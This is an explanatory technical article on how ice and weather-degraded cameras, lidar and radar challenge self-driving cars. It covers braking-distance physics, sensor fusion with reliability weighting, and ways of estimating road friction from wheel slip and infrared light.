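# Safety assurance for self-driving cars on icy roads and with degraded sensors

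## Why are ice and failing sensors hard for a self-driving car?

Software steers, accelerates and brakes a self-driving car using data from cameras, radar and lidar (a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses). Driverless taxi services began mostly in places with mild winters. In February 2025, passengers could hail a driverless taxi in San Francisco, Los Angeles or Las Vegas but not in New York, Toronto or London. Andrew Miller blamed mainly the weather when he interviewed Steven Waslander, who leads a winter-driving research programme at the University of Toronto, for Changing Lanes' *Automated Driving in Winter Conditions* that month.

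Winter driving is hard for people too. Waslander put the chance of an accident on a bad-weather day at 50 to 100 percent above normal. Müller and Müller, in *Comparison of standardised roughness measurement methods and friction potential tests*, attribute at least 3.6 percent of road deaths to icy roads and think the true share is higher. Ice reduces a self-driving car's grip on the road. Separately, snow, fog, glare and dirt reduce the information its sensors collect.

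### From sensor to brake

Most systems divide driving into steps. The sensors deliver raw images and clouds of distance points. Perception software turns these into a list of objects with positions, sizes and speeds, along with the lanes and the drivable surface. Prediction software estimates where each road user will be over the next few seconds. A planner then chooses a path and a speed, and a controller converts that plan into steering angle, drive torque and brake pressure. Some newer systems combine several of these steps in one large network, which still has to do the same jobs.

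Winter affects every step of automated driving. Waslander lists five effects: precipitation degrades the sensor data; the scene looks different, so perception has to work without the usual cues; people behave differently, sliding through stop signs or pushing cars out of snowbanks; lanes disappear and some descents become dangerous, which complicates planning; and the tyres may slip unpredictably. Errors in one step also affect the steps after it. If perception misses a parked van, even a good planner will not brake for it.

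### Who has to notice the ice

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Levels 1 and 2, the software is a driver-assistance system, even if it seems capable in clear weather. It does part of the driving, such as keeping the lane or the gap to the car ahead, while a human watches the road and must take over whenever the software falls short. An automated driving system (ADS), which covers Levels 3 to 5, does the whole driving task without human supervision. A Level 3 car still needs a person who can take over on request, and it keeps driving for at least several seconds after making the request. At Levels 4 and 5, the ADS must be able to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stop, without human help.

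If a driver-assistance system misses a patch of ice, the driver is responsible for noticing it. *Winter Maintenance Performance Measurement Using Friction Testing* (Zein, 2009) reports a Swedish experiment in which drivers judged friction very poorly. But a driver who sees frost on the verge can still slow down without estimating a friction value. A driverless car has no driver to do this, and as Müller and Müller point out, the vehicle has to obtain its information about the road by itself.

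Even a self-driving car that is meant to stay off icy roads has to recognise ice. Every ADS below Level 5 has an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its developers designed it, and a developer can leave ice out. But SAE International notes that some ODD conditions, including bad weather and hidden lane lines, can change quickly during a trip, and it leaves the ADS to determine when such a change requires it to stop driving normally. The car can't rely on a forecast for the whole city, which may not mention one frozen bridge.

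### Friction and braking distance

Tyres slide when the horizontal force between them and the road exceeds a limit. The friction coefficient, μ, is that limit divided by the weight the tyres carry. On a level road, a car of mass m weighs mg, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². Its largest braking force is therefore μmg, and dividing by the mass gives its largest deceleration, μg.

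To stop, the brakes must remove all of the car's kinetic energy, ½mv². The braking force does this over a distance d, so

½mv² = μmg · d, which gives d = v² / (2μg).

The mass cancels, so extra weight doesn't change the braking distance in this idealised case. The distance grows with the square of the speed, and halving the friction doubles it. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the formula gives about 12 m at μ = 0.8 and about 98 m at μ = 0.1.

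Müller and Müller measured friction on real roads by driving a route around Berlin and braking hard enough to trigger the anti-lock system at 32 chosen points, collecting 2,080 measurements in all. The friction coefficient ranged from 0.66 to 1.05 on dry asphalt, and from 0.5 to 1.05 across dry, moist and wet surfaces. For winter surfaces, Navin, Macnabb and Nicolletti (1996), in *Vehicle Traction Experiments on Snow and Ice*, tested a midsize car at −6 °C and found average braking coefficients of 0.35 on packed snow and 0.09 on bare ice. Putting these values into the formula gives the following distances.

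| Surface | Measured μ | Braking distance from 50 km/h | Braking distance from 80 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.66–1.05 | 9–15 m | 24–38 m |
| Lowest value over dry, moist and wet roads | 0.5 | 20 m | 50 m |
| Packed snow, −6 °C | 0.35 | 28 m | 72 m |
| Bare ice, −6 °C | 0.09 | 109 m | 280 m |

These figures are less certain than they look in a table. *Tire/Ice Friction Values* (1996) gives 0.10 as the customary figure for ice, but three years of winter road tests and controlled runs in an ice arena showed large percentage variations around it. Zein adds that friction values from different measuring devices are hard to compare. A ploughed and salted road may also still be slippery. According to Zein, Norway's standard requires friction of at least 0.4 on busy roads within a set time, but uses levels of 0.15 and 0.25 on quieter ones. At 0.15, a car needs about 66 m to stop from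 50 km/h.

The formula also assumes a level road and brakes that are already on. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examine what happens without those assumptions. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 7 m during a half-second response time. On a descent, gravity also works against the brakes, which matters much more on ice. A 5 percent downhill slope increases the braking distance from 12 to 13 m on a dry road (μ = 0.8), but doubles it to about 197 m on ice (μ = 0.1). On a 10 percent downhill slope with the same ice, the brakes cannot stop the car.

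### A shaded bridge in light snow

Suppose a Level 4 car is travelling at 50 km/h early on a winter morning, in light snow, with the air just below freezing. The road is wet and salted. A shaded bridge ahead has black ice on its deck, a clear glaze that formed overnight and leaves the dark road surface visible. Ice also covers part of the lidar's window, so the lidar still sends data but with fewer points from straight ahead. A broken-down van is standing on the bridge, 60 m past the near edge.

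An example with invented but plausible numbers shows how the two problems combine. The car reliably detects the van at 150 m with clean sensors in clear air, but only at 60 m with snow in the air and ice on the lidar. The response time is half a second, and the friction coefficient μ on the frozen deck is 0.1.

On an icy deck with unimpaired sensors, the car would need at most 105 m to stop and would have 150 m. On a dry deck with impaired sensors, it would need 19 m and have 60 m. It would stop in time in either case, but with both problems together it needs 105 m, has only 60 m, and hits the van at about 34 km/h. The car would have passed a test programme that tried slippery roads only with clean sensors and dirty sensors only on dry roads.

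Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-CASE*, build their controller around the combination of low grip and limited sensing. They describe the conditions with two numbers. The friction coefficient limits what the car can do, and "forward observability", which ranges from 0 to 1, limits what it can know about the road ahead. They point out that snow and rain reduce both at once, so the car faces its hardest decisions when both are lowest.

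Degraded sensors also make it harder to detect ice in advance. A method that measures friction through the tyres works only once the car is on the surface. Detecting ice further ahead requires something like a camera, and falling snow spoils the image.

### Wrong without a warning

Most of the software that interprets the scene consists of neural networks. Developers train a network by showing it many images or lidar scans labelled with the right answers and adjusting it until its answers match. This process does not train the network to detect scenes unlike its examples. It still produces an answer for such a scene, in the same format and often with a high confidence score.

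For example, the road-surface classifier in *VLM-CASE*, a research system that has driven only in simulation, uses the front camera image to label the road dry, wet or snow. Yang and colleagues took the weather and surface conditions from their simulator and added snow by hand, but they included no label for ice. Given an image of the frozen bridge, the classifier would have to choose one of its three labels, and "wet" would be a reasonable guess because black ice looks much like a damp road. The software checks only that each answer has the correct format and a permitted label, so "wet" would pass. The car would then drive onto the bridge with a friction value several times too high and no error message.

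A high classifier score does not by itself show that a label is right. The score usually measures how strongly the classifier favors that label over the other available ones, so a network can score "wet" far above "dry" when neither is right. Networks can also misread missing lidar points. In clear weather, a gap in the returns from the road ahead often means that nothing is there. A network that has learned this from clean data may treat a gap caused by an iced sensor window as free space.

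More winter data helps, and developers are collecting it, but it remains a small share of the total. *Creating an all-weather Driver*, published by the driverless-taxi company Waymo in October 2025, reported tens of thousands of miles driven in snow and more than 100 million fully autonomous miles overall. That is less than one mile in a thousand, though the ratio is rough because the two totals may count different kinds of driving. Waslander thinks a safety argument is hard to accept when a network gives a single answer and engineers just hope it is right. His group builds detectors that attach an uncertainty to each dimension of an object, such as the length of a car visible only from the front. It is a separate question whether these uncertainty estimates can be trusted on an unfamiliar road.

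### Three ways to fail on the bridge

If the car did hit the van, investigators would want to know whether it failed to detect the hazard, misjudged its severity, or judged it correctly but responded badly. The damage may look the same in each case, but the changes needed to the system would be very different.

The car may simply miss the hazard. Its classifier may label an icy bridge deck "wet", or the lidar may return too few points for the car to detect a van. Better sensors, cleaner sensor windows and more winter training data all help, as does a separate check that detects when the lidar has lost part of its view.

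A car can also detect ice but have only a rough idea of how slippery it is. This hardly matters on dry asphalt, where taking μ to be 0.8 when it is really 0.7 underestimates the braking distance at 50 km/h by less than 2 m. On the bridge, an error of the same size matters much more. With an estimate of 0.2, the planner computes a stopping distance of 56 m and keeps its speed because the sensors cover 60 m. But the true value is 0.1, so the car needs 105 m to stop.

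Better friction estimates are hard to get when they matter, because a car that crosses ice gently, as it should, gathers little evidence about how much grip it has left. *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (2026) compares several estimators in simulation. All of them need strong tyre slip to identify the friction, so the researchers had to make the simulated car drive aggressively. They expect worse results from natural driving.

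A car can also have correct information and still act wrongly. One cause is a rule with fixed numbers. Koopman and colleagues observe that safe following distances differ so much between an icy hill and flat, dry pavement that nobody would want to use a car that always kept the worst-case distance. If a developer tunes the limits for dry roads, the car is unsafe on ice. Waymo says that its cars distinguish snow, slush and ice from normal road and adjust speed, acceleration and braking when they detect lower traction. This is the right kind of response, but the company gives no figures for how often the detection or the adjustment is correct.

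Another cause is demanding more grip than the tyres can provide. Braking and steering draw on the same friction. *The relationship between connected and autonomous vehicles, and skidding resistance* (Bullas, Andriejauskas and colleagues, 2020) explains this with a "friction circle", whose edge marks the most combined force the tyres can produce in any direction. On the frozen deck, a car that brakes fully from 60 m away hits the van. If it only steered, it would move 3 m sideways in about 49 m, according to an idealised calculation that treats the car as a point. That is just enough to get past if the next lane is empty. If the planner commands hard braking and a swerve together, as it might on a dry road, the car gets too little of either.

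Even a cautious reaction can be wrong. If the car recognises that its lidar has iced over and stops on an icy bridge, the next driver to come out of the snow may not be able to stop in time to avoid hitting it.

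## How do snow, fog, ice and dirt degrade cameras, lidar and radar?

In the bridge example, falling snow and an iced lidar window together cut the distance at which the car reliably detected the van from 150 m to 60 m. A heater can melt the ice on the window, but it has no effect on snowflakes 30 m ahead. Snow can also bury the lane markings, so that even a clean camera in clear air cannot capture them.

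*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts the faults of cameras, lidar and radar into five categories by root cause.

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A part of the sensor wears out or breaks | A worn seal lets moisture into the lidar |
| Environmental | Outside conditions disturb the signal | Fog, falling snow, an iced window, low sun |
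| Calibration | The sensor's assumed position or settings are wrong | Vibration shifts the lidar relative to the camera |
| Software | The sensor's own firmware mishandles the data | A timing error pairs an old radar scan with a new image |
| Synergistic | Several causes interact | Moisture enters a cracked lens and condenses there |

Most winter sensor problems are caused by the environment rather than by a fault in the sensor. Possenti and colleagues relate this distinction to two safety standards. ISO 26262 covers electronics that malfunction, while ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but perform too poorly for the conditions. A lidar covered in snow falls under ISO 21448, and its laser, detector and data link may all pass their self-tests.

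### Lidar

A lidar measures distance by timing the echoes of its laser pulses. The distance is half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of light, so an echo from 60 m away arrives after 0.4 microseconds. The pulses leave at fixed angles, so fewer of them hit an object the farther away it is. The lidar used to record Boreas, a public driving dataset, spaces its pulses 0.2° apart horizontally and 0.1° apart vertically. That works out to about 180 points on the back of a van 2 m wide and 2 m tall at 60 m, but only about 29 at 150 m.

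Fog and snow weaken the pulse on the way out and the echo on the way back. The share of the energy that survives is

e^(−2σr),

where r is the distance and σ, the extinction coefficient, measures how much light the air removes per metre. Weather stations report visibility instead, which is about 3.912/σ, the distance at which an object keeps only 2 percent of its contrast. If visibility is 500 m, σ is 0.0078 per metre. An echo from the van then has 39 percent of its clear-air energy at 60 m, and 10 percent at 150 m. Possenti and colleagues use these formulas only to set the severity of simulated weather. A real lidar's range also depends on the target and the receiver, and snowflakes block a beam less evenly than fog does.

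Snowflakes also reflect light back to the sensor, an effect called backscatter. A flake a few metres away can return a stronger echo than a distant car, so the lidar records a point in mid-air and may miss the car behind it. According to *DSOR* (2021), which introduced a filter for falling snow, these false points concentrate near the sensor. Spray behind a lorry can produce similar false points.

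Some filters remove snow from lidar data by deleting points that have few neighbours or weak echoes, since snow tends to produce both. *LIORNet* (2026) trains a neural network to remove these points without hand-made labels. A dark car far away also returns only a few weak points, so a filter that deletes too many points can remove the car as well.

Ice or snow on a lidar's window blocks its beam. *K-Radar* (2022), a Korean dataset recorded in many kinds of weather, describes sleet freezing into a layer of frost on the front of the lidar. After five minutes of driving in heavy snow, a lot had built up and some objects ahead had disappeared from the scans. Light snow left almost nothing on the window, and raindrops slid off. Aksoy's *Are We Ready for Snow-tonomous Driving?* shows a much faster case, recorded in the EU project ROADVIEW, in which wet, sticky snow visibly degraded the lidar within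 8.5 seconds.

Filtering can't restore lidar points if the reflected light never reached the detector. Cleaning the sensor doesn't help either when the cause is in the scene. For example, water on asphalt absorbs laser light, which leaves gaps in the data where the road should be.

### Cameras

A camera records brightness and colour but not distance, which software has to infer from an object's size and position in the image or from several views. It captures far more detail than lidar or radar, and it is the only one of the three that shows whether a traffic light is red.

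Detecting an object in a camera image depends on contrast. Fog scatters some of the van's light out of the camera's line of sight and scatters other light into it, which makes the van and its background look closer to the same grey. The van's light crosses the air only once, so the fraction of contrast that remains is e^(−σr). At 500 m visibility, the van keeps 63 percent of its contrast at 60 m and 31 percent at 150 m. At night, headlights reduce contrast further by lighting up the fog or snow in front of the car.

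Low sun can saturate a camera's image sensor, and wet or icy roads also reflect sunlight into it from below. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five object-detection networks recognised a stop sign, mostly in simulation. Fog and low sun reduced recognition most, and the effect grew with distance. The networks were trained on a general collection of photographs, so the ranking of conditions probably applies to driving software better than the size of the drops in recognition does.

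A drop of water on a camera lens bends the light and blurs part of the image, while mud or snow blocks that part completely. It is hard to define how much dirt is too much. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) reports that people who label images of dirty lenses put the same blockage into different severity classes. Networks trained on those labels learn the same inconsistencies.

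Snow on the ground hides the lane markings that the software uses. *SnowyLane* (2025) simulates three stages of snow cover. In the first, the markings are still visible on a wet road between white verges. In the second, only tyre tracks show, and in the third, snow covers both the markings and the asphalt. The paper proposes finding the lane from delineators, the posts that mark the edge of many rural roads. This method doesn't require visible asphalt, but it only works on roads with posts, and the dataset is synthetic. A car can also use walls and poles to locate itself on a stored map, though snowbanks may have narrowed the road since it was mapped.

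### Radar

Car radar sends out radio waves, usually at about 77 GHz, with a wavelength of roughly 4 mm. Fog droplets are hundreds of times smaller, so they scatter the waves very little. The echo's delay gives the distance to an object, and its shift in frequency gives the speed at which the object is approaching or receding.

An older survey, *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021), puts the loss for 77 GHz radar at about 6 decibels per kilometre in snowfall of 10 mm per hour, with higher losses in wet snow. At that rate, a radar echo from 60 m away keeps about 85 percent of its energy. The survey gives a visibility below 100 m for such snowfall, and at that visibility the lidar formula predicts that a lidar echo from the same distance keeps less than 1 percent. Distance weakens radar echoes much more than weather does. In the radar equation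 in *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), the received power falls with the fourth power of distance, so the radar receives one-sixteenth as much power from an object twice as far away, even in clear air.

Radar's robustness comes with coarse resolution. The radar on the Boreas car has an angular resolution of 0.9°, or about 0.9 m at 60 m, while the car's lidar points are 0.2 m apart at that distance. The radar echo of the broken-down van could therefore merge with that of the bridge railing beside it. Metal railings can also bounce the signal and make objects appear where there are none. Newer "4D" radars also measure height, which helps to separate a van on the road from a sign above it.

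Ice on a radar's cover is often harmless, but water is not. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) cites one experiment in which an ice layer had no effect, whereas a film of water can bend the beam. In measurements for *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023), a radar recorded the fewest points from a test object in heavy rain, and a layer of water on the cover was one suspected reason. The radar also registered droplets in the air as detections. In Aksoy's recordings, the sticky snow that quickly degraded the lidar also degraded the radar, but more gradually. This fits the other findings, since wet snow contains water as well as ice.

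### How much detection suffers

Researchers usually score detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, report scores on K-Radar for finding ordinary cars. A detection counts only if its outline from above overlaps the true one by at least half. The table shows three of their systems.

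| Weather | Camera and radar | Lidar and radar | All three, with *RAF* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 39.9 | 76.8 | 82.0 |
| Fog | 66.3 | 89.7 | 93.9 |
| Rain | 40.0 | 78.2 | 82.6 |
| Sleet | 32.4 | 59.3 | 63.0 |
| Light snow | 57.4 | 80.9 | 88.5 |
| Heavy snow | 40.4 | 53.8 | 60.4 |

The lidar-radar system scores 23 points lower in heavy snow than in normal weather, but this difference doesn't isolate the effect of snow because the recordings come from different roads with different traffic. The system also scores 13 points higher in fog than in normal weather. Fog surely doesn't improve lidar, so the foggy recordings were probably easier. The networks also received data only up to 72 m ahead, the braking distance from 80 km/h on packed snow, so the scores can't show whether a car would detect an obstacle early enough at that speed.

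Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, found that lidar detection of cars improved as more snow fell. They used two datasets, WADS-3D from Michigan's Upper Peninsula and CADC from Canada, and sorted the scans by how many points came from falling snow. On WADS-3D, they tested five detectors trained only in clear weather, and all five improved as snowfall increased.

Falling snow still made detection less accurate. When Yang and Bos filtered it out of the WADS-3D scans, average precision rose by 6.72 percent on average, though filtering the lighter snow in CADC made almost no difference. Cars in the snowier scans returned more lidar points, which outweighed the harm from falling snow, and their average distance had not changed significantly. Snow lying on the cars probably explains the extra points. It makes a car bulkier and scatters laser light in all directions, whereas smooth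 paint can reflect a slanting beam away like a mirror.

This finding doesn't justify driving faster in a blizzard. Yang and Bos examined only cars, and they leave open whether pedestrians, who are smaller and rarely covered in snow, would benefit. The labels may also be biased. If snow hid a car so thoroughly that the annotators never marked it, the detector wasn't penalized for missing it. The finding does undermine earlier figures, including the drops of up to 50 percent in heavy snow that Yang and Bos cite from a 2024 study. That study pooled datasets from different lidars, so part of the drop may come from the equipment.

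Training a detector on more winter data is the most direct way to help it handle unfamiliar scenes. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) found that adding some real snow scans from CADC to a detector's clear-weather training data greatly improved its performance in snow.

### Combining the sensors

Most self-driving cars use sensor fusion, combining data from several kinds of sensor into one description of the scene. A fusion network turns each sensor's data into a grid of numerical features and then merges the grids. The simplest method gives each sensor a fixed weight. Other methods learn weights from the content of the features, so the network might rely on the camera for traffic lights and on the lidar for distances. These learned weights may not reflect whether a sensor is currently working properly.

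A degraded sensor can make the whole system perform worse than it would without that sensor. Park and colleagues looked separately at the K-Radar recordings in which weather had covered the entire camera image. A lidar-radar system scored 59.0 on these recordings. Adding the camera lowered its score to 55.6, and lowered a second system's score from 38.8 to as low as 25.4.

Their remedy is a reliability map, which estimates how much the network should rely on each part of the image. They trained it with labels that marked each image as clean, partly blocked or fully blocked. With the map, the two systems scored 59.0 and 38.4 on the blocked images, almost exactly what they had scored without a camera, and the camera still helped them in clear conditions. The labels were essential, because when the first system had to learn the map from its detection errors alone, its overall score fell from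 78.6 to 76.4, below that of the same network without any map.

Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, apply a similar idea to the whole driving task. They damaged simulated camera images and lidar scans in 13 ways, such as mud on the lens or a blocked wedge of the lidar's view, and recorded how badly each spot was damaged, from 0 to 1. They then trained the network to report an uncertainty V that grows with the damage M:

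V = V_clean · e^(αM).

With α = 3, a fully destroyed spot should get about 20 times the uncertainty of a clean one. The fusion step multiplies the features at each spot by e^(−ηV), where η is a learned positive number, so uncertain spots count for less. It also multiplies each sensor's features by an overall trust share. The two shares add to 1, and neither can fall below 0.15.

Tao and colleagues tested this on 36 simulated routes, with each fault lasting the whole route, and averaged three runs. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for collisions and traffic violations. With a damaged camera, the method scored 42.6, compared with 32.1 for TransFuser, an established fusion network that does not check the sensors' condition. The scores were 44.9 and 36.4 with a damaged lidar, and 38.2 and 24.5 with both damaged.

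These are real improvements, but the penalties still cut the score roughly in half, so the simulated car was far from safe. The test also used the same types of damage as training, though some of it was more severe. A gradual build-up of wet snow on a real car may look different.

With 90 percent damage to the lidar alone, its average weight fell from 0.25 to 0.01, but the same damage to the camera lowered the camera's weight only from 0.50 to 0.38. When both sensors were damaged, the camera's weight rose because the network's uncertainty estimate was much higher for the lidar. Since the weights always add up to 1, they can show which sensor is better but not that both are bad. The network has a separate output for overall uncertainty, which could be used to slow the car, but a shift in camera colours hardly raised the underlying uncertainty.

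### One storm, several failures

Extra sensors help most when they fail at different times. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one obstacle in a hundred. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same obstacle once in 10,000 cases. Now suppose half of each sensor's misses are what engineers call common-cause failures, in which wet snow covers both windows and both sensors miss the same obstacle. Both then miss the obstacle about once in 200 cases, fifty times as often, even though each sensor's own miss rate is unchanged.

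The K-Radar results suggest that such overlap occurs. Park and colleagues' lidar-radar system, which has no camera, scored 77.0 on recordings with a clean camera image but 59.0 on those where weather had covered the camera. The roads also differed, so weather may not explain the whole gap. Still, lidar seems less reliable in storms that block the camera.

Calibration faults and power failures can also affect several sensors at once. If the car's software has the wrong position for the lidar, it will place lidar points on the wrong parts of the camera image, and the two sensors' readings of a van will seem to conflict even though each is correct.

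### Are cameras enough?

Waymo combines cameras, lidar and radar. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and relies on cameras for both its driver-assistance system and its robotaxis. The best argument for Tesla's choice is that a car needs cameras anyway, for signs and traffic lights, and human drivers show that vision can be enough. Cameras are also cheap enough to put on millions of cars, which lets a company collect far more winter driving data than a small fleet could. In August 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, also argued that lidar and radar make a car less safe, because the software has to choose between conflicting readings when they disagree with the cameras.

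Park and colleagues found that adding a blocked camera made detection worse, so Musk's worry has some basis. But a reliability map removed nearly all of that harm, which is a reason to weight sensors properly rather than leave them out. Tao and colleagues likewise found that giving both sensors equal weight was the worst method.

The best argument for using several kinds of sensor is that they fail for different physical reasons. Fog that removes most of an image's contrast barely weakens a radar echo, and a lidar measures the distance to a van that the camera software has never encountered. On K-Radar, adding lidar to a camera-radar system raised its overall score from 41.5 to 66.4. This result doesn't settle whether cars need several kinds of sensor, because the networks were small by industry standards and processed a single low-resolution image. A company with much more data could narrow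 the gap, and no public test compares Tesla's cameras with Waymo's sensors on the same snowy road.

The comparison with human drivers is also weaker in winter. People look through a large windscreen with wipers and still crash more in bad weather. Tesla's forward cameras are also behind the windscreen, but its side and rear cameras are not. A good record in snow with the driver-assistance version is weak evidence of how the same cameras would perform alone, because a human can catch what they miss. On present evidence, several kinds of sensor are safer than cameras alone for driverless winter driving, although heavy wet snow can make them all fail at once.

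### Heating and cleaning

Developers keep sensors clear with heated windows, small wipers, jets of air or washer fluid, and coatings that shed water. A layer of ice 1 mm thick on a window of 100 cm² weighs about 9 g, and melting it takes about 3,100 joules. A 50-watt heater needs about a minute to supply that much heat, and longer if wind carries heat away. Aksoy's sensors degraded in 8.5 seconds, so a heater has to have the window warm before the snow arrives.

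Each method has side effects. Washer fluid runs out, can freeze on the window and blurs the view while it flows. A wiper briefly blocks the beam and may smear salt across the glass. A radar heater that melts snow without shedding the water could degrade the signal further, because water disturbs it more than ice does. If one pump and one tank serve every sensor, a single frozen hose leaves all of them dirty, which brings back the common-cause problem.

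## How can a car tell how slippery the road is?

Cameras, lidar and radar do not measure friction, even when they are clean. *Slip slope change detection based on active drive force excitation* (Fichtinger, Edelmann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways of estimating it. Effect-based methods use the car's own reaction, such as a wheel turning slightly faster than expected. They measure the real tyres on the real road, but only where the car already is. Cause-based methods infer friction from conditions that affect it, such as the look or temperature of the surface. They can be used to assess the road ahead, but how the tyres will respond remains a guess.

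### What gentle braking reveals

A braking car uses friction equal to its deceleration divided by g. At a gentle 1 m/s², that is 1/9.81, or about 0.1. If the tyres hold, the friction coefficient μ is at least 0.1. The car slows in the same way whether μ is 0.15 or 0.9, so its deceleration can't show how much more grip is available. The deceleration falls short of the requested value only when the braking requires more friction than μ, and by then the tyres are sliding.

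The tyres do give a small clue earlier. Rubber deforms under load, so a wheel that is driving the car turns slightly faster than one that rolls freely, and a braked wheel turns slightly slower. Wheel slip measures this difference:

s = (ωr − v) / v,

where ω is the wheel's rotation speed, r its radius and v the speed of the car. A slip of 0.002 means that the tread moves 0.2 percent faster than the car. A locked wheel on a moving car has a slip of −1.

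Tyre slip at first grows almost in proportion to the force on the tyre. Near the limit, a little more force produces much more slip, and beyond the peak force the wheel spins or locks. The height of that peak is μ. The curves for asphalt and ice have very different peaks but start out close together. Normal driving on a good road always stays in this first part of the curve.

### Estimating friction from wheel slip

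Gustafsson (1996), in *Slip-Based Tire-Road Friction Estimation*, built an estimator that uses only this first part of the curve and ran it for more than 15,000 km on a Volvo 850. The estimator works in five steps.

1. Compute the slip. The undriven wheels roll freely, so their speed gives the speed of the car, which the software compares with the speed of the driven wheels.
2. Compute the friction in use. The engine torque gives the force at the driven wheels, and dividing it by the load on them gives the used friction, u.
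3. Fit a straight line, s = u/k + δ, through recent measurements. The number k is the "slip slope". The offset δ is there because no two tyres have exactly the same radius.
4. Compare k with its usual value for these tyres on asphalt. Gustafsson suggests treating the road as slippery (μ of about 0.4) if k is below 90 percent of that value, and as very slippery (μ below 0.3) if it is below 70 percent.
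5. Check for sudden changes. The line averages over about a minute, so a separate detector adds up the recent differences between predicted and measured slip and raises an alarm when the total grows too large.

The differences in slip are tiny. With one make of tyre, k was above 47 on the roads with the most grip and below 40 on the most slippery. If the car is using a friction of 0.1, k values of 50 and 40 correspond to slips of 0.20 and 0.25 percent, a difference in wheel speed of 7 mm per second at 50 km/h. Losing 0.5 bar of pressure from a driven tyre also lowers k by 20 percent, as much as the change from 50 to 40. The estimator also has to stay off for the first 10 km, while the tyres warm up, and during braking and sharp bends.

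Gustafsson's prototype correctly warned of invisible ice on a highway, though μ there was about 0.4, far above the 0.1 of the frozen bridge. Later researchers doubt that the slope can give a value for μ. Fichtinger and colleagues write that the slope is not directly related to the maximum friction, and *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* warns of incorrect estimates on some surfaces. A sudden drop in k is still good evidence that the surface has changed, and Gustafsson was also more confident in detecting changes than in absolute values.

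### Why the warning comes late

Estimates improve as the tyres approach their limit, where the friction curves for different surfaces separate. According to research cited by Fichtinger and colleagues, a reliable estimate requires using about 60 percent of the available friction. On dry asphalt with μ = 0.8, this means braking at 4.7 m/s², which is too hard for passengers to accept as a routine check. On ice with μ = 0.1, 0.6 m/s² is enough. A car can therefore recognise ice by braking lightly, but testing the brakes on the wet road before the bridge would give no information about the deck.

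An all-wheel-drive electric car can vary the drive force at its tyres without changing speed. Fichtinger and colleagues repeatedly shift a little drive force from one axle to the other and back, keeping the total constant. In simulation and on a prototype, this let them detect changes in the slip slope during steady driving. The shifted force has to stay small because the car may already be on ice.

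Machine learning can find signs of a slippery road even when the car is just cruising. Hariharan, Basiri and Singh (2026), in *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals*, used about 30 hours of wheel speeds, torques and accelerations from an electric car on winter tyres, mostly cruising on public roads. Their better model recognised 92 percent of the snow and ice samples and 98 percent of the dry or damp ones. These scores may be too high, because each four-second sample began a tenth of a second after the one before, and the random split put nearly identical samples into the training and test sets. The researchers also left out wet roads, slush and changes of surface, so they did not test whether the model can detect the moment when a wet road turns to ice.

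Smoothing the model's output delays detection by about three seconds. At 50 km/h, the car would be 42 m onto the bridge by then, 18 m from the van. Gustafsson's alarm took only 0.6 seconds in a test where asphalt changed to gravel, but the car would still travel 8 m in that time. Even if the car detected the ice instantly at the edge of the deck, with 60 m left, μ = 0.1 and half a second to respond, it could stop only if it arrived at about 37 km/h or less, so it has to predict the ice before reaching it.

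### Looking for ice with cameras and infrared light

*Radar-Based Road Surface Classification Using Range-Fast Fourier Transform Learning Models* cites 3,944 black ice accidents and 95 deaths in South Korea from 2019 to 2023, a death rate per accident about 1.7 times the average for traffic accidents.

A neural network can estimate the type of road surface from the colour, brightness and texture in a camera image. *Current Non-Contact Road Surface Condition Detection Schemes and Technical Challenges* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists several such classifiers with accuracies of 92 to 97 percent. Snow and dry asphalt are easy to tell apart, so a high average can hide poor results on ice. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Method for Black Ice Detection on Roads Using Tri-wavelength Backscattering Measurements* (2020), black ice looks exactly like a wet road. Identifying the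 surface is also harder in the dark.

In principle a camera can assess the road as far ahead as it can see, but it views distant road at a very shallow angle. For a camera 1.5 m above the ground, a 5 m stretch of road that starts 10 m ahead spans 2.8° vertically. The same stretch spans only 0.11° when it starts 60 m ahead, so a frozen patch there may be only a few rows of pixels high.

Infrared sensors can distinguish ice from water because water absorbs more light than ice at 1,450 nanometres and less at 1,550 nanometres. Zhang, Azouigui and colleagues (2022), in *Near-infrared LED system to recognize road surface conditions for autonomous vehicles*, lit asphalt samples with three infrared wavelengths in turn and compared how much of each reflected back to a camera. Their best classifier labelled 97.5 percent of the ice pixels correctly and mistook 1.5 percent of the wet ones for ice.

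That result came from a dark laboratory, with the camera less than a metre from ice about 1 cm thick, and a road is much harder. When the ice began to melt, its signal resembled that of water, and melting ice is extremely slippery. Sunlight would also overpower the lamps, so the system would work only at night. The greatest obstacle is the viewing angle. At the flattest angle tested, a camera 0.7 m above the road would see about 10 m ahead. To see 40 m ahead, it would need an angle of 89° from the vertical, at which a smooth surface reflects almost all the light away from the car. Ma and colleagues describe one experimental sensor with a reach of 3 to 5 m, and a car at 50 km/h covers 5 m in about a third of a second.

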